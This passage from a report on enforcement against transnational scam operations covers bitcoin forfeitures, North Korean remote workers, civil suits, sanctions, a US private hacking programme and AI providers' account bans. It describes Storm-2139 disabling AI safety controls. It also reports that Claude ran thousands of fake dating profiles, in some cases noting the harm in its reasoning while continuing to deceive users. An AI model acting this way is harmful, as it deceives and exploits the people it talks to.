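US prosecutors could not put Chen on trial, but they could still sue for his money. On the day they unsealed the indictment, they filed a civil forfeiture claim for 127,271 bitcoin that the government already held, then worth about $15 billion. This kind of claim is made against the property, so it does not require a conviction or the owner's presence. The US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* calls the filing the largest forfeiture action in the department's history.

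The department has not explained how it got the bitcoin, and China has offered its own explanation:

| Issue | US government | Chinese authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's conduct | He ran forced-labour scam compounds and laundered the proceeds | He led a cross-border gambling and fraud syndicate |
| His return to China | Part of a "successful disruption" of a criminal group | A result of police cooperation with Cambodia |
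| The bitcoin | Criminal proceeds that it holds lawfully | Probably the product of a US-led state hacking operation in 2020 |

The Chinese accusation comes from a state cybersecurity agency, according to Caixin's *China Suggests U.S. Role in $15 Billion Bitcoin Hack* (2025). Someone took the coins in December 2020 from wallets belonging to LuBian, a mining business linked to Chen. The coins hardly moved until June 2024, when someone transferred them to new wallets. That history is consistent with a US operation, but also with a theft by an unknown person from whom the United States later obtained the coins. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, said it remained unclear whether the cause was a hack, an internal theft or a government operation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026).

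Another difficulty for prosecutors is that some of the frauds they describe most specifically took place in 2021 and 2022, after the coins had left Chen's wallets. In the best documented of these, more than 250 victims lost $18 million, about 0.1% of the bitcoin's value. Prosecutors also allege frauds going back to 2015, and they quote an associate's boast that the group earned more than $30 million a day in 2018. Earlier crimes could therefore have paid for the coins, but prosecutors still have to show that they did.

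Prosecutors have also made at least one mistake. The indictment included a photograph of a man tied up in an overturned chair as an example of Prince Group's violence. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found the same picture in a 2020 Mongolian web post about a medical mishap. A man in another photograph told the journalists that he had hurt himself in a drunken fight. These errors do not refute the ledgers or messages that prosecutors cite. A trial would normally expose and correct such errors, but one may never take place in New York.

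Chen's lawyers asked the court in March 2026 to dismiss the forfeiture case. US law often lets a judge stop a fugitive from contesting a forfeiture, but not if another country is detaining him for crimes there. Chen's detention in China may therefore have made it easier for him to contest this one. Prosecutors replied that he had no standing to make a claim. The court does not appear to have made a final decision.

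Dozens of other parties want the coins, which had fallen in value to about $9 billion by March. Some hold US court judgments against Iran for sponsoring terrorism and say that LuBian mined the bitcoin there. Hundreds of people who say they are scam victims have also hired lawyers. The Justice Department rejected many of the victims' claims, partly because they could not connect their losses to these coins. One lawyer, Daniel Thornburgh, spent a week in Cambodia interviewing former scam workers and found little documentation that would help. Any records or testimony that Chen could provide are now in China.

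### Qian Zhimin's bitcoin in Britain

Britain and China have a similar dispute over money from a fraud that did not involve AI. Qian Zhimin sold fraudulent investments in China between 2014 and 2017, then fled with a computer containing a bitcoin wallet. British police arrested her in 2024, and she is now in a British prison for money laundering. Britain holds more than 61,800 of her bitcoin.

In September 2026 a court in Tianjin agreed to hear prosecutors' request to confiscate 61,896 bitcoin held in Britain, according to Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case*. On 12 October the High Court in London ruled that Chinese law governs the victims' claims but did not decide who owns the coins, according to EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain*. A Chinese confiscation order would not move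 the coins unless British authorities gave effect to it.

Prosecutors in Tianjin put the losses at about $2.9 billion, while the bitcoin was worth about $5.1 billion in October. If victims received only what they had lost, more than $2 billion would be left over, and the choice of law may decide whether they can claim any of it. The number of victims is also uncertain, with Tianjin prosecutors counting more than 102,000 investors with losses and Caixin (2026) putting the number of people defrauded at over 128,000.

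This dispute has gone further than Chen's in one respect, because Britain has convicted Qian and described how it obtained the coins. British prosecutors have also told the court that China could run a compensation scheme for the victims. Nobody has publicly proposed a comparable arrangement between Washington and Beijing.

### North Korean remote workers

North Korea is the clearest case of a state that itself benefits from impersonation. Its IT workers take remote jobs under false names, and the government keeps much of their pay. A UN panel estimated in 2024 that the scheme earned $250 million to $600 million a year.

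A worker, who may be in China or Russia, applies for a programming job using an American's identity. If he is hired, the employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States. A paid helper there installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so he appears to be logging in from an American home. The helper may also receive the salary and pass it on.

AI makes parts of this fraud easier. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 held four video interviews with a software engineer and hired him, but he turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity and an AI-altered stock photograph. Microsoft has since reported that such workers use AI to put their faces on stolen documents and have experimented with voice-changing software. But the fraud worked before these tools existed, and it still requires only a stolen identity and a helper with a spare room.

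In December 2024, US prosecutors indicted 14 North Koreans linked to two companies, one in China and one in Russia. The companies allegedly earned at least $88 million over about six years and ordered workers to make at least $10,000 a month each. Such orders from state-controlled companies would be much stronger grounds for holding a state legally responsible than a scam centre's bribes to police. None of the 14 appears to be in US custody.

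China and Russia also have a more specific obligation than the disputed duty to prevent harm. In 2017 the UN Security Council gave all countries until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning income on their territory, with few exceptions. The resolution is hard to enforce because both countries have vetoes on the council, and Russia used its veto in 2024 to end the panel that monitored compliance.

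Arrests outside the rival state can disrupt these schemes. Christina Chapman ran a "laptop farm" at her home in Arizona, where the FBI found more than 90 computers. The scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at more than 300 US companies and earned over $17 million in about three years. In 2025, a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. As in the New York case, prosecutors did not need to prove any use of AI.

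Seizing a laptop farm cuts off many workers at once and gives investigators a list of employers to warn. In June 2025, US authorities announced searches of 29 suspected farms in 16 states. But Chapman's operation earned about $5.7 million a year, only 1 to 2 per cent of the UN panel's estimate for the whole scheme. North Korea can also recruit new helpers online. Arresting helpers probably raises the scheme's costs more than it reduces its workforce, since the people doing the jobs remain abroad.

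Authorities can sometimes seize stolen money more easily than they can arrest the thieves. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced in November an action to forfeit $1.1 billion that North Korean hackers had taken from the exchange Binance a month earlier. That is less than a fifth of the more than $6 billion stolen, but it far exceeds the UN panel's estimate of what North Korea earns from remote work in a year.

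### Choosing what to do

A government that cannot reach a suspect still has choices:

| Choice | What it can achieve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Share evidence with the rival | A local arrest or trial | The rival may misuse the evidence or punish witnesses |
| Wait for the suspect to travel | A trial in the victim's country | It may take years, and the rival may retaliate |
| Indict without custody | A warrant, and support for seizing assets | No verdict unless the suspect turns up |
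| Accept a foreign trial | Some punishment | The charges may leave out foreign victims |
| Accuse the state publicly | A warning to companies and a diplomatic cost | It reveals what investigators know, perhaps without changing anything |

Sharing evidence has partly worked even with Russia. In January 2022, after receiving information from the United States, Russian security services detained members of REvil, a gang that extorted companies by locking their files. The cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Russian courts later convicted several of the men, mainly over stolen payment-card data, but the gang's best-known attacks on American companies went largely unpunished.

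Prosecutors can wait for a suspect to leave the rival state and enter a country that will extradite him. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, in Milan, and Italy extradited him to the United States. The US Department of Justice accuses him of hacking as a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security, so his case concerns alleged state-directed espionage rather than fraud. But the same method works for fraud suspects who travel, and it doesn't require the rival state's cooperation.

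Arresting a suspect outside a rival state can still provoke that state. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, because the United States wanted her on bank fraud charges. Within days China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It released them in September 2021, immediately after Meng went free, but denied any connection. Few fraud suspects matter as much to their governments as Meng did, but Canada would have to consider the risk if Helen's operator had powerful friends.

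Even a convicted suspect may not serve the full sentence. Vladislav Klyushin, a Russian businessman, was serving nine years in the United States for a fraud that used hacked company information when the US government returned him to Russia in a 2024 prisoner exchange.

Indicting a suspect who is not in custody is often the simplest step, but it leaves the allegations untested. US courts generally cannot begin a serious criminal trial unless the defendant is present, and Canadian law is similar. Prosecutors who hope to catch the suspect abroad do better to keep the charges sealed, while a government that mainly wants to warn employers or banks has reason to publish them. Canada could start with a sealed fraud charge against Helen's operator and wait for him to travel. If he showed no sign of doing so, it could later send China an evidence file.

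### Abuse and selective enforcement

A democracy that cooperates with a rival can become complicit in a political prosecution, because fraud is a convenient accusation for a government that wants to silence a critic. Russia repeatedly asked INTERPOL to help it catch Bill Browder, an investor who campaigns against the Kremlin, for alleged tax offences and fraud. INTERPOL refused because it considered the case mainly political.

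INTERPOL's constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters, and it can cancel a red notice that breaks this rule, but the cancellation may come too late to prevent a long detention. In July 2021 Morocco arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur activist whom China accused of terrorism, on a red notice. INTERPOL cancelled the notice within weeks, but Morocco held him until February 2025. Police who receive a notice for fraud should therefore look for evidence of a loss, such as named victims and payment records, before they detain someone because of it.

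Operation First Light, a legitimate INTERPOL operation against fraud, also receives funding from China's Ministry of Public Security, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*. The funding is not evidence that China chose the targets, but it gives other member countries a reason to ask who chooses them.

Limiting what the rival receives is a more practical safeguard than refusing all cooperation, which would protect fraudsters along with dissidents. Canada could send China the payment records for one wallet but withhold the names of workers who had escaped from the compound. Canada would also need an assurance about the death penalty before extraditing anyone, and it might reasonably want one before handing over evidence in a case like Chen's.

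Selective enforcement is harder to prevent. Asia Times relays an argument that scammers can lower their risk by targeting Americans instead of Chinese citizens, and that China uses the scam centres as a pretext to expand its security presence in Southeast Asia. The Record reports that some US officials have made similar accusations about Chinese influence. Some evidence suggests that China prioritises crimes against its own citizens. *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Cambodia sent China another alleged leader of the network, Liu Ren, in June 2026, and that Chinese police emphasised gambling platforms that had solicited Chinese citizens.

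The United States also concentrates on crimes against its own citizens, as most countries do. This becomes a problem for foreign victims when the country holding the suspect has no interest in their losses. If a Chinese court convicts Chen only of offences against people in China, the verdict will not establish that he defrauded the Americans who paid into the Brooklyn accounts. US law would still permit a trial in New York, but China would have to let him go there.

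## Lawsuits, sanctions and government-authorised cyber operations

If Helen's operator stays in China and nobody puts him on trial there, other countries can still act against the websites, servers and payment services he depends on. A company can sue him without knowing his name, and a government can cut him off from banks. Since August 2026, the United States has had a plan to let private companies hack groups like his.

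### How a company sues people it cannot name

US courts let a company sue unknown defendants as "Does". The platform that ran the newsreader's advertisement could sue "Does 1 to 10" for computer fraud and misuse of its trademarks, and list the domains and servers they use.

The company usually starts by asking for a temporary restraining order without warning the defendants, who might otherwise move everything. It must show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. It normally posts security, which can compensate a defendant if the order proves wrong. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and a hearing on a longer injunction follows.

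The operator will probably ignore the order, so the company enforces it through intermediaries. Verisign, a Virginia company, runs the central register of .com names, so a US court can have a .com site redirected even if the registrar, the server and the fraudster are all abroad. US hosting companies can disconnect servers and preserve their contents. A foreign host can often ignore the order unless it has US business it could lose.

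The court can let the company notify the defendants by email and on a public website. Microsoft used such a notice in a malware case to tell "Does 1 to 5" that they could lose by default if they did not respond. Meanwhile, the company can subpoena registrars, email services and payment firms for the defendants' names. If no defendant appears, the judge can enter a default judgment, generally accepting the company's factual claims without a trial.

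Defendants who do appear can get a default set aside. In 2021 Google sued two men, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, over a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The court clerk entered a default in February 2022, but the judge set it aside after they argued that Google had not served them and that the court lacked jurisdiction. They still lost after failing to cooperate in exchanging evidence, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*. The botnet outlasted the first court order, and the security company Nozomi Networks traced a new campaign to June 2022, six months after that order.

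### Lighthouse

Lighthouse was a phishing kit that criminals rented to send text messages about undelivered parcels or unpaid tolls and collect card details on fake websites. Google sued its unnamed operators in New York on 12 November 2025. The company said Lighthouse had more than a million victims in 120 countries and helped criminals steal between 12.7 million and 115 million US credit cards, according to Decipher's *Google Wants to Snuff Out ‘Lighthouse’ Phishing Kit* (2025). The top of that range is nine times the bottom, so the estimate is very rough. The case does not appear to involve AI.

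Google's general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, told Michigan Public (2025) that the goal of the lawsuit was deterrence, and that a ruling would give Google a legal basis for asking other services to take down parts of the network. Google did not expect to put anybody on trial. It identified one alleged member only by the alias "Kun Lun", and a person using that name denied any involvement.

The day after it sued, Google said Lighthouse had shut down. The group reportedly told its customers on Telegram that it had lost a cloud server because of complaints and would restore the service. *Google Gets Injunction in SDNY RICO Suit Against Phishing Scammers Using Lighthouse* (Lee, 2025) reported that the judge did not hold his hearing until 25 November and that he granted an injunction. Publicity and complaints to hosting companies may therefore have done more to disrupt Lighthouse than the injunction.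 It is unclear whether Lighthouse itself came back.

Other kits stayed in use. Google sued the makers of Darcula in December 2025 and the makers of Outsider in June 2026. It had detected more than 1.5 million web addresses linked to Outsider between November 2025 and April 2026, according to Paubox's *Google sues makers of AI-powered phishing kit*. Lighthouse's customers therefore had plenty of alternatives, though these figures don't prove that they switched to Outsider. Google does allege AI use in the Outsider suit, saying that the kit came with instructions for generating phishing sites with AI tools, including Google's own Gemini.

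Most sites built with these Chinese kits sit on servers belonging to Tencent and Alibaba, according to the security company Silent Push. Ford Merrill, a security researcher, told Krebs on Security (2025) that Google could take a default judgment to the two companies and threaten to add them to the case if they did not shut the sites down. The threat might work because both companies do business in the United States. Merrill described the defendants in that scenario as having been "found guilty", but a default judgment is a civil ruling, not a criminal conviction. heise online's *Google sues phishing cartel* predicted that one of Google's phishing suits would end in a default judgment, with no immediate consequences for anyone in China.

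### Storm-2139

Microsoft got further in identifying people. In December 2024 it filed a lawsuit in Virginia against ten unnamed defendants over a network it calls Storm-2139. Members collected login credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed, used them to enter the customers' AI accounts, and disabled the safety controls. They then sold access to others, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025). AI was central to this case, but the alleged aim was not to trick anybody into paying.

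The court let Microsoft seize a website the network used. According to Information Security Buzz, members then argued and speculated about who was who, and some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. By February 2025 Microsoft had used its own investigation and court-ordered disclosure to name four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam (Microsoft, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025). It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names (Candid.Technology, *Microsoft starts naming miscreants in its AI service abuse lawsuits*).

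These names are still only Microsoft's allegations. The company said it was preparing criminal referrals, but no arrest or conviction appears to have followed. There is also no good public evidence of whether the network rebuilt its service.

### Sanctions and banking cut-offs

US sanctions freeze a named person's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them. The sanctions automatically extend to any company that is at least half owned by sanctioned people. Foreign banks often comply too, because they need dollar accounts at US banks. The Treasury can also list crypto addresses, which exchanges and stablecoin issuers then usually block.

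Sanctions can work quickly in countries where a US court order has no force. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned Chen Zhi's Prince Group. Within days, the Cambodian subsidiaries of four South Korean banks froze about 91 billion won ($64 million) of the group's deposits.

FinCEN has barred US banks from keeping accounts for Huione Group, a Cambodian payments business that it concluded had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. It proposed this rule in May 2025 and finalised it in October. US banks must also take steps to stop foreign banks from serving Huione through their US accounts. Unlike sanctions, the rule does not freeze Huione's money.

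Crypto services have found ways around sanctions. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange popular with ransomware gangs, in April 2022. According to US prosecutors, Garantex then changed its wallets daily so that American exchanges would not recognise them. Police seized its websites in March 2025, and its customers' funds moved to a new exchange, Grinex, which the Treasury sanctioned that August. A scam centre's payment service could evade sanctions in the same ways, although Garantex itself was not mainly a scam service.

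Sanctions also matter less to people who earn their money locally. A landlord who collects rent in Myanmar, for example, may never need a US bank. On 19 November 2026 the Treasury sanctioned Zhao Hui, who allegedly leased a scam compound from Prince Group, and two commanders of the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, a Myanmar militia it had sanctioned a year earlier. *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026) reports that the commanders own land near the Thai border and provide security to scam operators, but does not mention AI.

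President Trump's Executive Order 14390, of 6 March 2026, also targets governments. The White House's *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026) directs the Secretary of State to ensure that countries that tolerate scams "face consequences", such as aid cuts, visa restrictions, trade penalties and the expulsion of complicit diplomats. The November sanctions named only individuals and companies.

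### The August 2026 memorandum

The executive order also called for a plan to involve private companies. On 12 August, in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), Trump ordered a programme under which they can hack foreign criminal groups for the government:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may take part? | US companies, large or small, that pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security |
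| Who approves an operation? | Two directors, one from each department, who must consult each other and give written approval before the company acts |
| Who can be a target? | Foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the US government, US persons or US interests, unless they are part of a foreign government or wholly run by one |
| What may companies do? | Secretly enter systems to gather information; manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems and data |
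| What may the directors not approve? | Anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force or armed attack under international law |
| Is there a bond? | The departments may require one of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract |
| What is secret? | An annex that governs the approval process, the choice of targets and how agencies avoid disrupting one another's operations |

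The bond is optional, although Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, describe it as compulsory.

A robbed bank cannot use the programme to strike back on its own. The law firm WilmerHale stresses this in *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* and compares the programme to ordinary contracting under government control. The bank can, however, pass what it knows to an approved company, which can then propose an operation.

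Helen is Canadian, so her loss alone would probably not qualify. The operator's group would qualify if it had also robbed Americans, and it might qualify because it abused a US platform. A contractor could then try to reach the computer where the operator runs the open-weight voice model, which no AI company can switch off.

No operation appears to have begun, though outsiders might not hear of one because surveillance operations are meant to stay hidden. The two directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures, and no operation may go ahead without them. On 15 October the government was still arranging to staff the programme's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*). Nobody seems to have published any procedures since. The directors' first report is due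 by 8 February 2027 and goes to White House officials rather than the public.

The Threat Disruption Center, which the same two departments announced on 19 November, is a separate project. Greig reports that it has already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites. Its member companies act under their own terms of service, and courts authorise any seizures, so the center's work is not evidence that the hacking programme has started.

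### The case for letting companies hack

The US government argues that criminals abroad have faced too few consequences and that it should use the skills of US companies. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* lists impersonation scams among the targets. CSIS, a Washington think tank, largely agrees, arguing in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that companies could add much-needed speed and scale, particularly against scam compounds.

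The law firm Steptoe thinks courts probably lack the speed and technical expertise to approve effective operations. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* cites TrickBot, a botnet that criminals rented for attacks. In 2020 a Virginia court allowed a technology company to disrupt it, and the company's effort and US Cyber Command's together eliminated 94 per cent of its servers. But TrickBot recovered, and by February 2021 the security company Check Point ranked it as the most widespread malware in the world. Speed was apparently not the main problem, since TrickBot's operators were still free to rebuild it.

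### Hitting the wrong target

A company might attack the wrong group, or a criminal group that works for a government. The memorandum's exclusion is much narrower than the ban on operations against "state-associated groups" that CSIS describes. Clarke and colleagues point out that a gang that receives state support can still be a target. The government must also assume that a group is not part of a state, or wholly run by one, unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

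That assumption makes approval easier without making mistakes less likely. *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the line between criminal hackers and the government is hard to draw in Russia. CSIS warns that working out a group's ties can take months, and the chance to act may be gone by then.

The government's main safeguard is that officials from two departments review every proposal and check it with the State Department, the military and the intelligence agencies. This makes it harder for a company to exaggerate a threat to win work, but it is less effective at catching an error in intelligence that all of these bodies share. No judge is required to approve an operation against a foreigner abroad.

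Even an attack on the right group can harm other people, because fraudsters rent space on servers that honest businesses also use. Court orders carry the same risk. In 2014 Microsoft used one to take control of domains belonging to No-IP, a Nevada internet company, to stop malware, and cut off many of No-IP's legitimate customers. It began returning the domains within days.

Under the memorandum, a company that exceeds its approved limits must stop, minimise what it has collected and notify the government. The examples given all involve American people and systems. A Thai clinic that lost its patient records would have no right to compensation under the memorandum, which creates no enforceable rights for anyone. The $1 million bond might not help the clinic either, because it penalises a breach of the company's contract and nothing in the memorandum directs the money to whoever was harmed.

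The clinic could try suing the company. Crowell's *License to Hack* (2026) warns participants that they are not protected from civil claims for collateral damage. Chertoff's *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026) says a contractor may have some protection when it does exactly what the government ordered, but much less when it goes further. It adds that an AI agent that exceeded its limits would be acting outside government supervision, which could leave the company liable. This risk gives companies a reason to be careful, but a foreign victim would have to find out who did the damage before suing.

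### Sovereignty and retaliation

A US contractor who accesses a computer in Cambodia without Cambodia's consent is exercising American power on Cambodian territory. The memorandum does not require the other country's consent, but it does require the programme to respect US international obligations, and the Justice Department must review operations that involve those obligations. Governments disagree about whether every unauthorised intrusion violates sovereignty, so Washington could approve an operation that Cambodia considers illegal.

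US approval would not protect the contractor's staff from foreign law. Cambodia could charge them and have them arrested when they travelled, as the United States did with Xu Zewei, the alleged contractor for Chinese intelligence. Xu's case differs in an important way because his alleged targets were not criminal gangs. Even so, a country that finds an intruder in its networks may not accept that the intruder was only pursuing criminals. WilmerHale also notes a recent UK Supreme Court ruling that foreign states have no immunity from civil claims for hacking people in Britain.

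Criminals may also retaliate. Storm-2139's members published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers in response to a lawsuit, and companies told CSIS that they feared for their staff, especially if the targets included drug cartels. The ban on operations that amount to a use of force reduces the risk of escalation between states, but it does not protect employees from having their home addresses posted online. CSIS wants the Justice Department and the FBI to prepare protection plans, but the memorandum does not mention any.

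### Losing the evidence

Destroying a scam server could erase the chat logs and ledgers that prosecutors need. The requirement to coordinate with federal law enforcement should prevent most damage to US cases. It does not cover Canadian police, who could lose the evidence against Helen's operator without knowing an operation had taken place. A contractor could copy the server first, but the public rules do not require it.

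Copied evidence might still be hard to use, because prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence to the defence could expose a company's tools and staff in court, as Crowell warns.

### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Standard of proof | Speed | Can it be reversed? | Remedy for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency court order | The company will probably win and faces irreparable harm | Days | Usually; the court can return a domain | Ask the judge to lift it; claim against the company's security |
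| Default judgment | The judge generally accepts uncontested facts | Months | Yes, if the court sets it aside | Appear and contest it |
| Sanctions | Officials need reason to believe the target meets the legal criteria; courts defer to them | Immediate once announced, after an investigation | Yes, but lost business may not return | Petition the Treasury, then sue |
| Banking cut-off | Reasonable grounds to find a serious money-laundering risk | About five months for Huione, from proposal to final rule | Yes, by repealing the rule | Comment on the proposal; sue |
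| Authorised cyber operation | No public standard for identifying a target | Unknown | Surveillance can stop; destroyed data may be gone | The company must stop and report; no right to compensation under the memorandum |

All of these standards are lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. That is easier to accept for seizing a domain, which a judge can soon return, than for wiping a server, which is hard to undo. CSIS suggests starting the hacking programme with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' crypto wallets. That seems sensible, because the government could return the coins if it had targeted the wrong person.

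## Whether bans by AI companies can replace state enforcement

An AI provider can stop serving a customer without the help of a judge, a treaty or a foreign police force. If the French company discovers what Helen's operator is doing with its chatbot, it can close his account that afternoon, whether he is in Cambodia or China. An account ban, in which a company withdraws a user's access to its service, therefore works as well in a rival state as it does at home. But the operator loses only one of his tools, and he remains free and still has Helen's money.

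### How a provider finds a network

An investigation usually starts with a warning from software or a tip from outside. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses classifiers, programs that sort conversations into acceptable and suspicious. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says these classifiers are versions of Claude, each of which monitors conversations for a particular kind of misuse as they happen.

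Scammers sometimes expose themselves by accident. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that sent one of its mass text messages to an OpenAI investigator. People who joined the network's WhatsApp groups saw half a dozen apparent investors discussing their trades. The scammers had written all of these messages and translated them from Chinese in a single block.

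Scams are hard for software to recognise because most individual requests look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places requests such as translating a text or building a website in a "gray zone", and says the company looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. For example, one person translating a love letter is unremarkable, but 40 accounts sending the same letter to different men are probably part of a scam.

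Staff then look for the group's other accounts by checking for shared payment cards, devices and scripts, much as police would. It makes sense to finish this before banning anyone, because the first ban warns the rest of the group. The provider then closes the accounts together, tries to stop the users from signing up again and shares indicators, such as web domains and phone numbers, that other companies can look for in their own records.

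The provider also has to decide whether to tell the police. The best-documented case concerns violence, not fraud. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Canada who had described scenarios involving guns. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. It later told Canada's AI minister in a letter that it had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required.

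In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and eight people died. The shooter turned out to have had a second ChatGPT account. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that OpenAI has since promised to alert police sooner, even if a user names no target or time. But a threshold based on imminent violence gives staff little guidance on when to report a scam.

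### The Poipet network

The Cambodian network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026 shows how much of a fraud operation an AI provider can see. Following a lead from WhatsApp, investigators found users running several kinds of fraud. Some built trust through dating profiles, then offered investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others represented gambling sites and urged people to act before a fake bonus expired. A third group posed as law enforcement and demanded fines for serious crimes.

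The scammers used ChatGPT to produce messages, forged documents, advertisements and a fake trading screen. They told victims to pay deposits or activation fees and to send screenshots of the transfers.

The network also used the same accounts for office work. Users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits. They also translated discussions about expired visas, and some conversations touched on whether trafficked workers could face prosecution. OpenAI considered this evidence and the records of debts and escape attempts consistent with forced labour, but could not establish any individual's circumstances.

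According to the scammers' messages, some of their hundreds of targets had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses. OpenAI banned the accounts and took steps to make it harder for the users to return. It also shared its findings with "relevant authorities", which it did not name.

OpenAI reported no arrests, raids or recovered payments, and none appear to have followed in the four months since. Police may be working on the case privately. But if some of those workers were captives, the ban did nothing to free them, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone else tried to.

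### More automated operations

The fake dating agency that OpenAI reported in February 2026 relied more heavily on automation. It bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. There, employees and software continued the conversation until a "mentor" pressed him to pay for a series of tasks.

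The staff called the final demand the "kill". They used ChatGPT to write reports listing each victim, the employees assigned to him and the amount they hoped to take. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but it was closer to $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, again judging mainly from what the scammers had typed.

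Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger operation, in which a Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, although Claude operated about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages under more than 4,700 invented identities. At least 25,000 people took part in these conversations, and they had to buy credits once they used up their message allowance. Anthropic does not estimate how much they spent.

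The studio hired real people for video calls, and another company's model suggested replies for them to send. A third model made profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, so no single exchange revealed the fraud. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character in its replies.

Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies. It also told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their reviews. This may matter more than the bans because the studio needed the app stores to reach its customers.

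### What the companies publish

Google publishes less about this kind of fraud. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) focuses on hacking and influence campaigns. Google says it limits misuse of its Gemini model with classifiers, protections built into the model and account closures.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest detailed fraud case | Poipet network, July 2026 | Dating apps, September 2026 | None in the May 2026 summary |
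| Main methods of detection | Automated flags, human review, outside tips | Classifiers and investigators | Classifiers and threat researchers |
| Response | Bans; shares indicators; hinders return | Bans; shares findings; adjusts safeguards | Disables accounts; adjusts safeguards |
| Accounts banned, all causes | No total in its threat reports | 11.4 million, January to June 2026 | No total in the May summary |
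| Police referrals, all causes | More than 200, July to September 2026 | No total in its threat reports | No total in the May summary |

OpenAI's 200-plus referrals may not include any fraud cases. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown and that the figure appeared in a post about violence. Anthropic's practice is also unclear. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two voluntary reports to police in six weeks, with no published threshold for either. At least one concerned an alleged threat.

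### How scam workers use AI

The best evidence from inside scam centres comes from Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance and investment scams, mostly trafficking survivors, and from late 2024 onwards they asked interviewees about AI. All 34 people they asked said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 had instructions to reach it through a VPN.

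Most of the scam workers in the study who used ChatGPT did so to translate, to improve a draft or to write a reply after pasting in the victim's messages. Fewer than 35 per cent described more automated methods, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once. The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the group may not represent all scam workers. Their accounts are still strong evidence that scam workers routinely used ChatGPT.

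AI could take over much of the remaining work. In one Myanmar operation, 87 per cent of the roughly 300 staff found victims and won their trust, mainly through scripted text conversations. Senior staff then took over to extract the money. Insiders said the main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. The dating apps suggest that cost no longer stops every operator, although a studio that sells message credits runs a different business from a compound that takes people's savings.

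Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could do the job. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, without knowing that one was software. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (about four).

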